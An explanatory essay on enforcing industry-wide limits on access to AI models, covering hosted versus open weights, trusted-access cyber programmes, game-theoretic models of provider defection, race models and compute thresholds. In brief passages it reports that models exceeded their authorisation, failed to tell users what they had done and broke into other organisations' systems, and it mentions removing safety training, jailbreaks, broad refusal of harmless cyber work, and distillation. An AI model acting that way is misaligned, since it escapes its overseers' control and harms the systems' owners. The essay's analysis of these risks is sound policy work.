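# Enforcing industry-wide restrictions on access to AI models through standards and regulation

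## What an access restriction is and who has to keep it

An access restriction is a rule that limits who may use an artificial intelligence (AI) model or one of its capabilities, or on what terms. Providers must follow the rule. A provider is a company that offers a model to others, whether or not it developed the model. In 2026 the US companies Anthropic and OpenAI restrict the help their strongest models give with hacking. Anthropic does the same for parts of biology, and the US government has intervened several times to decide who gets access.

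Cybersecurity shows why such a rule might be wanted. A model that can find a flaw in a program can help its maintainers fix it or help a criminal break in, and the two requests can look alike. This ability is now significant. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into a hardened simulated company network on their own in testing by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute had not planted a way in.

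### API access and open weights

The restrictions a provider can enforce depend on where the model runs. A model's weights are the numerical parameters that turn an input into an output. Under application programming interface (API) access, the weights stay on the provider's computers, and customers send requests to them. Because the provider handles every request, it can check who is asking, filter the question and the answer, and close the account. With open weights, the developer publishes the file of parameters, and anyone with suitable hardware can download it and run the model without sending requests to the developer.

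Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, describes a model as both information, which people can copy and pass on, and a tool, which people can use without knowing how to build it. A hosted service lets people use the tool without giving them the information. Shevlane doubted that a developer could get the same control by publishing an incomplete model. Microsoft researchers tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were sometimes offensive, by releasing it without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either could not run it or found substitute code online that gave them full use of the model.

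Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a host can do after release: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, detect unusual activity, revoke access, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and retire the model. Once somebody has downloaded the weights, the developer loses these powers over that copy. Whoever holds the copy can also easily remove the safeguards trained into it. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. Other researchers also removed protections from a closed model through an interface that let customers train it further, but a provider can notice such an attack and cut off the account.

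A developer cannot take back an open model after releasing it. Websites that distribute models can delete their copies, which stops many casual users, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a determined user can still find a copy stored elsewhere. A host that discovers a fault fixes it for every customer at once, while a fix to an open model reaches only the users who install it.

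These are two points on a scale that runs from models nobody outside the developer can use to projects that publish weights, data and code without conditions. Openness lets people run a model privately, adapt it to a neglected language, study its flaws and depend less on a few large companies. The case against open weights therefore depends on a model's particular capabilities, and it is weak for a model that could do little damage.

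### The forms a restriction takes

The bluntest form is to refuse some requests from everyone. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's generally available models block most cyber work, harmless or not, and it is still trying to reduce mistaken refusals. A provider can also send a request to a different model instead of refusing it. Anthropic did this with some high-risk questions about cybersecurity and biology when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

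A provider can instead offer the restricted capability only to verified users, which is known as trusted access. These users can have the same underlying model as the public. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page describes Fable 5.2, which is on general sale, and Mythos 5.2, which only vetted organisations may use, as the same underlying model. The terms of access strongly affected the results of a test reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). Anthropic gave one model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten multi-stage hacking challenges, with five attempts at each. With the safeguards for the public, every attempt stopped at the first prompt. With the safeguards for verified defenders, the model completed 4 of the 50 attempts, and with those for approved penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission, it completed 34.

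Other restrictions exclude people by country or employer, regardless of how they intend to use the model. In June 2026 a US directive barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) summarises press reports that the US government had also kept British officials from testing advanced American models, and that it had reversed that decision by October.

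Developers can also delay a release. OpenAI staggered the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the US government's request, and officials reportedly wanted to approve customers one by one, according to IBTimes UK's *GPT-5.6 Rollout Delayed* (2026). Delays are usually meant to give defenders a head start. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic study of release decisions, compares an immediate public release with one that gives the defender the model first and leaves the attacker a generation behind. In its model, the attacker can prepare an attack sooner than the defender can ship a repair, so the head start has to cover that gap.

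Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives the condition for success exactly. Let T_P be the time at which the chosen defenders have their protection working, T_S the time at which a capable attacker gets an equivalent model by some other route, and τ the date of public release. The delay produces an exclusive head start only if

T_P < min(T_S, τ).

A hospital that needs four months to install its patches gets no such head start from a delay of ninety days.

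Finally, a developer can withhold a model altogether. Complete secrecy about a finished model is hard to study, and most cases known to outsiders are partial. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 and gave it to roughly 50 partners, who used it to search their own software for flaws. The company added about 150 more partners in June.

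### Who controls what

Several parties have a hand on access, and none of them holds all of it.

| Party | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Developer | The model's training and safeguards, and whether the weights leave the building |
| Cloud company | The machines on which hosted models run, and records of who rents them |
| Reseller or application builder | Contact with the final customer |
| Chip maker | The supply of processors for training and running models |
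| Standards body | The wording of common technical requirements |
| Regulator | Legal duties, inspection and penalties |
| User | The account, its login details and what the answers are used for |

The developer is often not the company that serves the customer. For example, OpenAI's restricted cyber models are also sold through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026) reported that OpenAI might limit its more permissive models for customers who came through third-party platforms, because it could see less about who was using them and why. OpenAI also forbids approved customers from reselling their access or sharing it with outsiders. Cloud companies can see things that developers can't, though, and Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) discusses earlier proposals that they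 should keep records, verify what their customers are doing and enforce the rules against them.

A standard can specify how a provider identifies a user and what records it keeps, but it cannot settle who must comply, who inspects or what the penalties are. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* assigns those decisions to governments.

For now, developers mostly decide who counts as a trusted user. Shevlane anticipated the objection that this concentrates power in companies with a commercial interest in the decision. He replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules and leave companies to apply them, as shops do with a legal drinking age. Toh and Jain would have independent evaluators sort models into access levels. They consider self-assessment by developers fast but unchecked, and legal thresholds authoritative but slow and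 coarse.

### From staged release to trusted access

The practice began in 2019 with GPT-2, an OpenAI language model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. It therefore released the smallest of four versions in February, larger ones in May and August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the intervals gave OpenAI time to study the risks and everyone else time to adapt. Meanwhile, four research organisations worked with OpenAI to study misuse, bias and the detection of machine-written text.

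People outside OpenAI rebuilt the model before the nine months were over. A student at the Technical University of Munich decided not to publish a rebuilt version after talking to researchers. A group at Brown University published theirs, partly to prove that rebuilding the model was feasible. Solaiman and colleagues found minimal evidence of misuse, and conceded that motivated people could replicate whatever OpenAI held back.

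Shevlane used the term "structured access" for controlled interaction with a model that users can neither copy nor alter. He did not count GPT-2, because OpenAI had only chosen which files to publish and when, and had no say over them afterwards. His early example was its successor, GPT-3, which OpenAI offered to approved users through an API. OpenAI allowed some uses, banned others such as spam, and judged doubtful ones case by case. A developer can lose this control if the model's weights leak. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before a planned release of the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) records that the weights leaked after 12 days.

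Earlier restrictions mainly aimed to keep capabilities from people who would abuse them. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on AI and cybersecurity, argued that developers should also actively get those capabilities to defenders. It proposed promoting low-risk capabilities openly, controlling the distribution of riskier ones, and denying access to the most dangerous by default, with exceptions for some defenders. The programmes of 2026 follow much the same pattern. OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February and has since renamed it Daybreak. Anthropic gave its first partners access to Mythos in April, and in October it opened an expanded verification programme with three levels of access.

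RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from a British defence and security institute, treats these access restrictions as the consolidation of a practice that started with GPT-2. It criticises companies for still setting their terms separately, with no shared standard for who gets access and no clear recourse for rejected applicants.

### Three ways a restriction fails

The lack of a shared standard matters because each company's restriction covers only its own models. An attacker can use any model that is capable enough, and can go to whichever provider screens its users least. The least careful provider of a capability therefore determines how well the public is protected from its misuse. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they could release them without safeguards against misuse.

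In Commey's model, an attacker with several independent routes to a capability gets it as soon as the first route opens, and if each route has a constant chance of opening per year, the chances add up. Suppose, with invented figures, that three providers would each let a determined attacker through after three years on average. The attacker then waits one year on average. If one provider closes its route completely, the wait rises to a year and a half, and if a second does so, it rises to three years. The first closure adds six months and the second adds eighteen, so most of the benefit comes only when nearly every provider has joined. If the third provider sells access to anyone, the attacker does not wait at all.

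That arithmetic applies to attackers who will search for gaps. Commey distinguishes them from opportunists, whose numbers grow as access becomes easier. An incomplete restriction can still be useful, because it may stop a bored teenager even if a state agency finds a gap in a day.

Restrictions break down in three ways, which need different remedies. The first is defection, in which a provider that has accepted the common restriction, or is legally bound by it, still sells, releases or poorly secures the capability. Some developers have publicly committed to protecting their weights against criminal groups and insiders, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that others have made no public commitment. Technical controls are little help against a provider that does not want them to work. Ansari reviewed twenty ways of monitoring, verifying and limiting the use of running models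 and found that the commercial technology for fifteen of them was already in production, but these controls depend on the cooperation of the company operating them.

A user can also evade the checks of a provider that is doing its best, by borrowing a verified colleague's login, lying about the purpose, or finding a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. The November update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites tests in which skilled attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. RUSI describes a case from late 2025, reported by Anthropic, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. Better verification and filtering reduce this kind of failure, but fining the provider's competitors does not.

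In the remaining case, a supplier outside the restriction offers the same capability. The Brown University group broke no promise, since it had never made one. A foreign company or an open-weight developer may be in the same position, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of open-weight models as a shared international problem because the risks cross borders as soon as the weights are released. Whether a release counts as defection or outside supply depends only on whether the rule covers the company that made it. Audits and penalties work on companies the rule covers. For other companies, the options are to extend the rule to them, cut off something they need, or prepare for the capability to spread.

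A rival developer that evades a provider's checks may also become a supplier that no rule binds. It can collect the model's answers in bulk and train its own model on them, a technique called distillation. Shevlane suggested capping the number of queries per user as one defence, but a cap works only if the provider can tell users apart.

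## Working out who gains by breaking the restriction

Fines, audits and published test results solve different problems. A fine for selling the restricted capability adds little if no provider wants to sell it. But if providers earn more by selling it freely than by restricting it, they will eventually break any promise that nobody enforces. Anyone designing a restriction therefore has to estimate what each provider would earn by complying with it and by breaking it, and how both amounts depend on what rivals do.

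### A two-provider example

Suppose two providers, A and B, each have a model that can find and exploit software flaws. Each can sell that capability to anyone or only to vetted customers. The illustrative figures below are each company's profits for one period, say three months, after subtracting its own losses from misuse, such as lawsuits and lost customers.

| | B restricts | B defects |
|---|---|---|
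| **A restricts** | A earns 100, B earns 100 | A earns 85, B earns 130 |
| **A defects** | A earns 130, B earns 85 | A earns 90, B earns 90 |

Whatever B does, A earns more by defecting: 130 instead of 100 if B restricts, and 90 instead of 85 if B defects. B faces the same choice. In a single round, therefore, both defect and earn 90, although each would have earned 100 if both had kept the restriction. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

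*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) makes a similar argument about spending on safety. A company that cuts its safety work can get ahead, but its rivals then cut theirs to keep pace, and all of them end up roughly where they started, with riskier products. The argument applies only where moving first brings some advantage, which isn't the case in every market. Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, but they don't cut safety in this way. The paper's most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers already make unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. Similar pressures on AI providers would lower the 130 in the example.

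The figures include only the companies' own gains and losses. If a criminal uses A's model to attack a hospital, the hospital's losses do not reduce A's profit unless a court, a regulator or A's customers make A pay for them.

### When the same companies meet again

Providers compete every quarter, so each can respond to what the other did in the previous one. Suppose A keeps the restriction until it catches B breaking it, and from the next quarter both sell freely and permanently. Let d be the discount factor, the value today of one unit of profit a quarter from now. Let p be the probability that A catches B in any quarter when B breaks the restriction.

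B gains 130 − 100 = 30 by defecting for one period. With probability p, it then earns 90 instead of 100 in every later period. A loss of 10 per period, starting one period from now, is worth 10 × d/(1 − d) today. Restraint pays B at least as well as defection if p × 10 × d/(1 − d) is at least 30. Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) gives

d·p·(100 − 90) ≥ (1 − d)·(130 − 100).

If detection is certain, p = 1 and the condition becomes d ≥ 0.75. If A detects only half of defections, d must be at least 30/35, or about 0.86. The same threshold applies to a provider that plans to keep defecting until its rival notices, because it faces the same gamble each period.

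A firm's quarterly discount factor can fall to around 0.75 if it expects the contest to end soon, though ordinary interest rates alone would not bring it nearly that low. Suppose B values profit next quarter at 97% of profit now, and sees a one-in-five chance each quarter of pulling so far ahead that A's retaliation could no longer hurt it. Its effective discount factor is about 0.97 × 0.8 = 0.78. That is high enough to sustain restraint if A is certain to detect defection, but too low if A misses half of defections. Askell and colleagues warned that very rapid progress could make AI development more like a single round than a repeated game, which weakens the case for cooperating.

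Even when the condition holds, restraint is possible but not guaranteed, because two providers will still both defect if each expects the other to. A provider that loses customers for an unrelated reason may also wrongly conclude that its rival has cheated and retaliate, ending a restriction that nobody had broken.

### How large a penalty has to be

A regulator can add a penalty, F, when the threat of retaliation is too weak. In a single round, a lone defector expects to earn 130 − pF, compared with 100 for restraint. The penalty deters defection if

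p × F > 30.

To deter defection, the probability of detection times the penalty must exceed the gain. A fine must be above 60 if the regulator detects half of defections, and above 300 if it detects one in ten. If the companies also expect to meet again, the prospect of retaliation helps deter defection, so the fine can be smaller. With d = 0.6 and p = 0.5, the expected loss of future profit is 7.5, so a fine of 45 is enough.

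The relevant gain is the extra profit a developer makes by breaking the restriction, which could be very large for a popular model. A California law fines developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own published safety frameworks, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). One such fine could not deter a developer that expected to gain more than $1 million from a breach, even if it were certain to be caught.

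### When a provider needs only assurance

Suppose a provider that defects while its rival restricts earns 95 instead of 130, and the other payoffs stay the same. It might earn 95 if most of its customers disliked the looser policy, or if it expected to pay for much of the damage. It now does best by restricting when its rival restricts, since 100 is more than 95, but it still does best by defecting when its rival defects, since 90 is more than 85. The companies therefore face an assurance problem, in which both prefer that both restrict and neither would gain by defecting alone, but each may defect out of fear that the other is about to.

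If a provider believes that its rival will restrict with probability q, it earns 85 + 15q on average by restricting and 90 + 5q by defecting. Restricting is therefore better when q is above one half, and credible information that the rival is complying can solve the problem without a fine. The same information would not help in the original example, because defecting pays better there at every value of q.

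If a provider were certain that all its rivals would comply, it would still sell the capability freely in a prisoner's dilemma but would restrict it in an assurance problem. Companies have an obvious reason to say they would restrict it, so their past conduct is better evidence of which case applies than their statements.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a study of competition between states, summarises how other researchers apply the assurance view to the race for superintelligence. They argue that racing raises the risk of great-power war and loss of control for everyone, so mutual restraint serves each state's own interest. This argument applies only partly to a restriction on hacking tools, because most of the damage from a criminal's attack falls on the victims, and a provider may feel very little of it.

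Providers may also have no shared interest in the restriction. If each earned 110 when both sold freely and 100 when both restricted, the threat of retaliation would not deter them and information about rivals would not matter. Game theorists call this deadlock. Each round in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has such payoffs, since two players who develop unsafely get 2 each and two who develop safely get 1 each. Over the whole race, however, unsafe players risk losing everything. Two safe players expect 59 points each, and two unsafe players each expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding that loss, so safe play is better for both once the risk passes about 13%. A regulator facing companies in deadlock likewise has to make them bear more of the risk before it can expect them to cooperate.

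### Which instruments change which number

Askell and colleagues list five conditions that help companies cooperate: high trust, large shared gains from cooperation, small losses for a company that cooperates when others don't, little gain from defecting alone, and large shared losses if everyone defects. Trust corresponds to q in the assurance problem, and the other conditions correspond to the four payoffs. The table gives examples of instruments that could change each of these values. Thresholds for d assume that detection is certain and start from 0.75.

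| Figure | Instruments that could change it | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 100, when both restrict | Government purchases of vetted access; legal protection for providers that comply | Raising it to 110 lowers the threshold for d to 0.5 |
| 130, for a lone defector | Liability for misuse; exclusion from public contracts | Lowering it to 120 lowers the threshold for d to 0.67 |
| 85, for a lone restrictor | Contracts reserved for compliant providers; a right to suspend the restriction if rivals defect | No effect on d; in the assurance problem, raising it to 88 cuts the required q from 50% to 29% |
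| 90, when both defect | Liability that applies to every provider | Lowering it to 87 lowers the threshold for d to 0.70 |
| p, the chance of detection | Audits, test purchases, protection for staff who report breaches | Halving it raises the threshold for d to 0.86 |
| F, the penalty | Fines, suspension of a licence | Must exceed 30 divided by p in a single round |

Increasing what providers earn when they all comply discourages cheating more than an equal cut in what a cheat earns, because it both reduces the gain from cheating and increases what a cheat stands to lose. A restriction that lets providers profit from vetted access should therefore be easier to sustain than a ban on selling the capability to anyone. But profitable access also gives providers a reason to vet loosely, which only a higher chance of detection can counter.

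Some instruments change several figures at once. Liability for misuse lowers both the 130 and the 90, and may lower the 100 if approved customers also cause harm.

### More competitors

Adding competitors generally makes restraint harder because a lone defector can take customers from several companies instead of one. If that doubled its gain from 30 to 60, the threshold for d would rise from 0.75 to about 0.86, even if defection were always detected. With more rivals, companies may also find it harder to work out which one cheated, and retaliating by selling freely also hurts companies that complied.

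A provider also needs more assurance about each rival as the number of rivals grows. With one rival, it needs to be more than 50% confident that the rival will comply. With five, it needs to be about 87% confident in each, assuming they decide independently and a single defection does as much damage as it would with one rival.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built an early formal model of an AI race that also shows the effect of numbers. In their model, n teams each have a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and each chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. It succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, e, runs from 0, where a team does not mind a rival winning, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If nobody knows anyone's capability,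 each team chooses

s = μ/(en),

or complete safety if that figure is 1 or more. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose s = 0.5 and face a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams choose s = 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%. Halving the enmity would let two teams choose complete safety.

Extra teams generally increase the danger, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. Only weak teams cut corners in that situation, and they are less likely to win against many opponents.

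### What race models say about information and common rules

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information about capabilities can make a race more dangerous. With two teams and the same values of μ and e, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds if the teams learn their own capabilities, or everyone's. A team that learns how strong its rival is can see when a little less safety would win the race. Information is still valuable in the assurance problem, because learning whether a rival is vetting customers doesn't show a provider when it could win by being less safe.

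However, audits often reveal something about capability as well as compliance, so a designer has to know whether revealing capability is harmful. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reached a more favourable result about openness than *Racing to the Precipice* did. In their model, two firms can speed up or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, restraint is harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh's result is probably the better guide, because real providers can respond to each other, whereas the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose only once. This holds at least while information arrives quickly enough to act on.

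In Fudenberg and Koh's model, capabilities that run ahead of safety create a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not. When it is intermediate, racing and pacing are both equilibria, much as in the assurance problem. When it is high, pacing remains an equilibrium but racing does not. Misuse of a hacking tool seldom threatens to put every provider out of business, so a restriction on such tools probably falls near the low-risk end unless governments increase the companies' own losses.

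*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares restraint by one lab with a rule that binds every lab. In the paper, three competing labs take 18 months to go through the last stage of AI development, from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human experts in every field. A common rule on how much computing power goes into research would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit. The 18-month and 75% figures come from a published scenario, not from measurements, so the comparison is more informative than the numbers.

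Gan's results also suggest that a common rule has to limit whatever the companies compete on. Requiring every lab to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety would lower the probability of catastrophe only to 53.6%, because the labs would still gain by being faster. By analogy, a standard that makes every provider keep better records may do little if each can still win business by approving more customers.

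A different remedy in Gan's model is for every lab to publish its capability findings at once. No lab could then get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace. This remedy suits an access restriction poorly, because the findings would also reach the people the restriction is meant to exclude.

All of these models concern the speed or safety of development, and none includes customers who want access. Several are very small. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, has two identical players that learn about safety at the same fixed rate. The paper acknowledges that private companies and smaller states could join a real race.

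### The image models of 2022

Image generators released in 2022 are an early example of a restriction under competition. In April, OpenAI opened DALL-E 2, which produces pictures from written descriptions, to people on a waitlist. Stability AI published the weights of a rival model, Stable Diffusion, in August, and OpenAI dropped its waitlist in September. This order of events is consistent with competitive pressure but does not prove that Stability AI caused the change, since OpenAI had begun admitting people in much larger numbers in July.

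Once anyone could download a substitute, OpenAI's waitlist protected the public less and still turned away customers. OpenAI was like a provider choosing between payoffs of 85 and 90. Stability AI had never agreed to restrict access. Publishing weights makes a repeated game close to a single round, because retaliation cannot undo the release.

Most of the harm fell on outsiders. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reports that Stable Diffusion 1.5 was found to be able to generate child sexual abuse material only after its release, and copies of the model still circulate widely. The article also describes how careless releases strengthen the argument for further ones, because a company may see little reason to hold back its own dangerous model if others are going to exist anyway.

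### How OpenAI responded to Mythos Preview

When Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026, its rivals had an opportunity to sell similar capabilities more widely. OpenAI partly took that opportunity on 14 April, when it announced it was extending its own programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of security teams. It also offered the most thoroughly vetted users GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses fewer security requests. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted the expansion with the roughly 40 organisations then getting Mythos Preview.

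OpenAI presented wider access as a matter of principle in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), arguing that nobody should decide centrally who gets to defend themselves and that objective identity checks should replace case-by-case decisions. The Next Web, in *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders*, called this the opposite bet to Anthropic's and judged GPT-5.4-Cyber less capable than Mythos at finding flaws. A weaker model might justify wider access even without competition, and OpenAI's programme predated the Mythos restriction.

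The gap in capability soon narrowed. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of a stronger model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. It was roughly on par with Mythos, according to a source in Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). OpenAI offered it only to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure and competed on how many users it would verify and how quickly. A company facing the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma would have sold such a model to anyone once it had caught up.

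That conduct looks more like an assurance problem, but there are other explanations. The new models had already started a debate in the White House about keeping them from criminals, so OpenAI may have expected the government to respond if the company sold access more freely. Competition can also weaken a restriction gradually. If each provider loosens its approval process a little to win customers from the other, both can still describe their access as vetted long after the checks have stopped excluding many people.

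SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* attributes the success of Anthropic's early-access period to one company's choice, with no lasting system behind it. That choice was easier because Anthropic had the capability first. No equivalent product was on sale, so Anthropic risked losing few buyers by restricting access, and its decision in April is weak evidence of how it would act under closer competition.

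### Safety frameworks that depend on rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic both address rivals' conduct in their policies on severe risks. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed and to announce any adjustment publicly. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. OpenAI has since said that the framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

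The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The first group includes its existing protections against help with chemical and biological weapons. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that some of the industry recommendations were previously commitments Anthropic made on its own. Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem: if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

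The policy also makes some commitments conditional on rivals, for models able to automate or greatly speed up AI research:

- If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will match or exceed their protections, and delay if necessary.

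If a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic commits only to making a significant effort to match it.

Conditional promises suit an assurance problem well. A provider that promises to restrict access if others do gives them a reason to start, and if they don't, it loses less than it would by restricting unconditionally. However, the conditions are hard to verify. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether they apply, so a rival could take adequate precautions without triggering the matching commitment. Independent verification would make these promises more useful.

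OpenAI's clause could work as the threat of retaliation that sustains restraint in the repeated game. It also reduces OpenAI's loss if others defect. But if a company can relax its safeguards after a rival's release, standards could fall step by step, with each company citing the last one to move. Stelling and colleagues raised this concern after reviewing twelve companies' frameworks, several of which measure risk relative to competitors. They also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including pausing development, which makes it hard for rivals to know what they can rely on.

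### Models held back in autumn 2026

Both companies held models back later in the year without any binding agreement that their rivals would do the same. On 28 September OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems said the model fell short in staying within its authorisation and in telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also paused training its most advanced models the week before.

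On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had paused general release of new advanced models and moved the start of its next major training run from November to January. He called the delays costly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause was partial, since Anthropic had continued to update its existing top models, and smaller research projects went on.

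These decisions are evidence that competition does not always drive companies to release as soon as they can. It is less clear how much they show about access restrictions, because OpenAI was worried about what its model might do without permission, whereas an access restriction deals mainly with what customers might do with a model that works as intended. An agent that exceeds its instructions is a poor product as well as a danger, so releasing it may not have been profitable even if no rival followed.

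The companies were also under unusual scrutiny. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists incidents, made public from July onwards, in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into other organisations' systems, mostly during testing. OpenAI announced its decision on Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Amodei said no safety incident had caused Anthropic's delay, but the earlier incidents meant that another failure would do more harm to every company.

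Both companies used their pauses to argue for regulation (Grande, 2026). Amodei said that voluntary measures were insufficient and that only law could ensure widespread compliance, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). A company that is willing to hold back but doubts that its rivals will do the same would want such a law. An established company might also want one if it expects the rules to burden newcomers more, a motive that critics have raised, as Fudenberg and Koh note. A company would show restraint more convincingly by keeping a profitable model off the market while a rival sold an equivalent one, because it would then be accepting the 85 by choice.

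## Deciding which capabilities to restrict, for whom and for how long

A provider can earn more by breaking a restriction if it covers harmless models or turns away honest customers, because the provider can then make the sales that its competitors have given up. The restriction's designer has to decide what brings a model under it, who may use the model anyway, and when the restriction ends.

### Training compute as a trigger

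The cheapest trigger to measure is the amount of computing used in training, which a developer can estimate at almost no cost before training starts. It is counted in floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. As Toh and Jain note, the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Executive Order 14110, a 2023 US order since revoked, set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶. Both measures put duties on developers and did not restrict customers' access, but someone designing access restrictions could use the same thresholds to decide which models to limit to vetted users.

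Compute thresholds become outdated because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. If training efficiency improves by a factor g each year, a capability that needs C operations today will need C/gᵗ operations after t years. With g = 3, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, almost low enough to fall below the EU threshold as well.

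Three times a year is probably too low an estimate of algorithmic progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates close to it, but existing estimates mostly leave out gains from the later stages of training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* tries to include those gains, and its best estimate is about 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a higher estimate, based on the falling cost of matching capabilities that earlier models had reached.

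| Efficiency gain per year | Operations needed after two years, starting from 10²⁶ | Time until 10²⁵ is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 years |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years |
| 10 times | 10²⁴ | 1 year |
| 50 times | 4 × 10²² | 7 months |

Even the estimate of 10 may be out of date. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI also spent more on computing, so this speedup does not translate directly into an efficiency factor. However, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that efficiency gains depend heavily on scale. For very small training runs, the gain over a decade could be only 20-fold, compared with an earlier overall estimate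 of 22,000-fold. Someone with little computing power may therefore catch up more slowly than the table suggests.

The US threshold of 10²⁶ operations already looks too high. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used less, including some that advanced the frontier (reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that this count includes the later stages of training, though a reply there adds that Anthropic's largest models may still exceed 10²⁶. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. If efficiency improves 10 times a year, that reduction would offset about one year of gains.

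A regulator can keep lowering the compute threshold, but each cut extends the rules to more models that could do little harm. *The Closing Window* (2026) predicts that this method will become infeasible if training efficiency keeps improving, for instance once a single consumer graphics card can train a dangerous model.

Providers can also get under a threshold deliberately, for example by training a large model, keeping it in-house and selling a smaller one distilled from it. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities while using 3% of its training compute. A rule could also count the larger model's compute, but this fails when that model belongs to a rival that keeps its compute figures secret.

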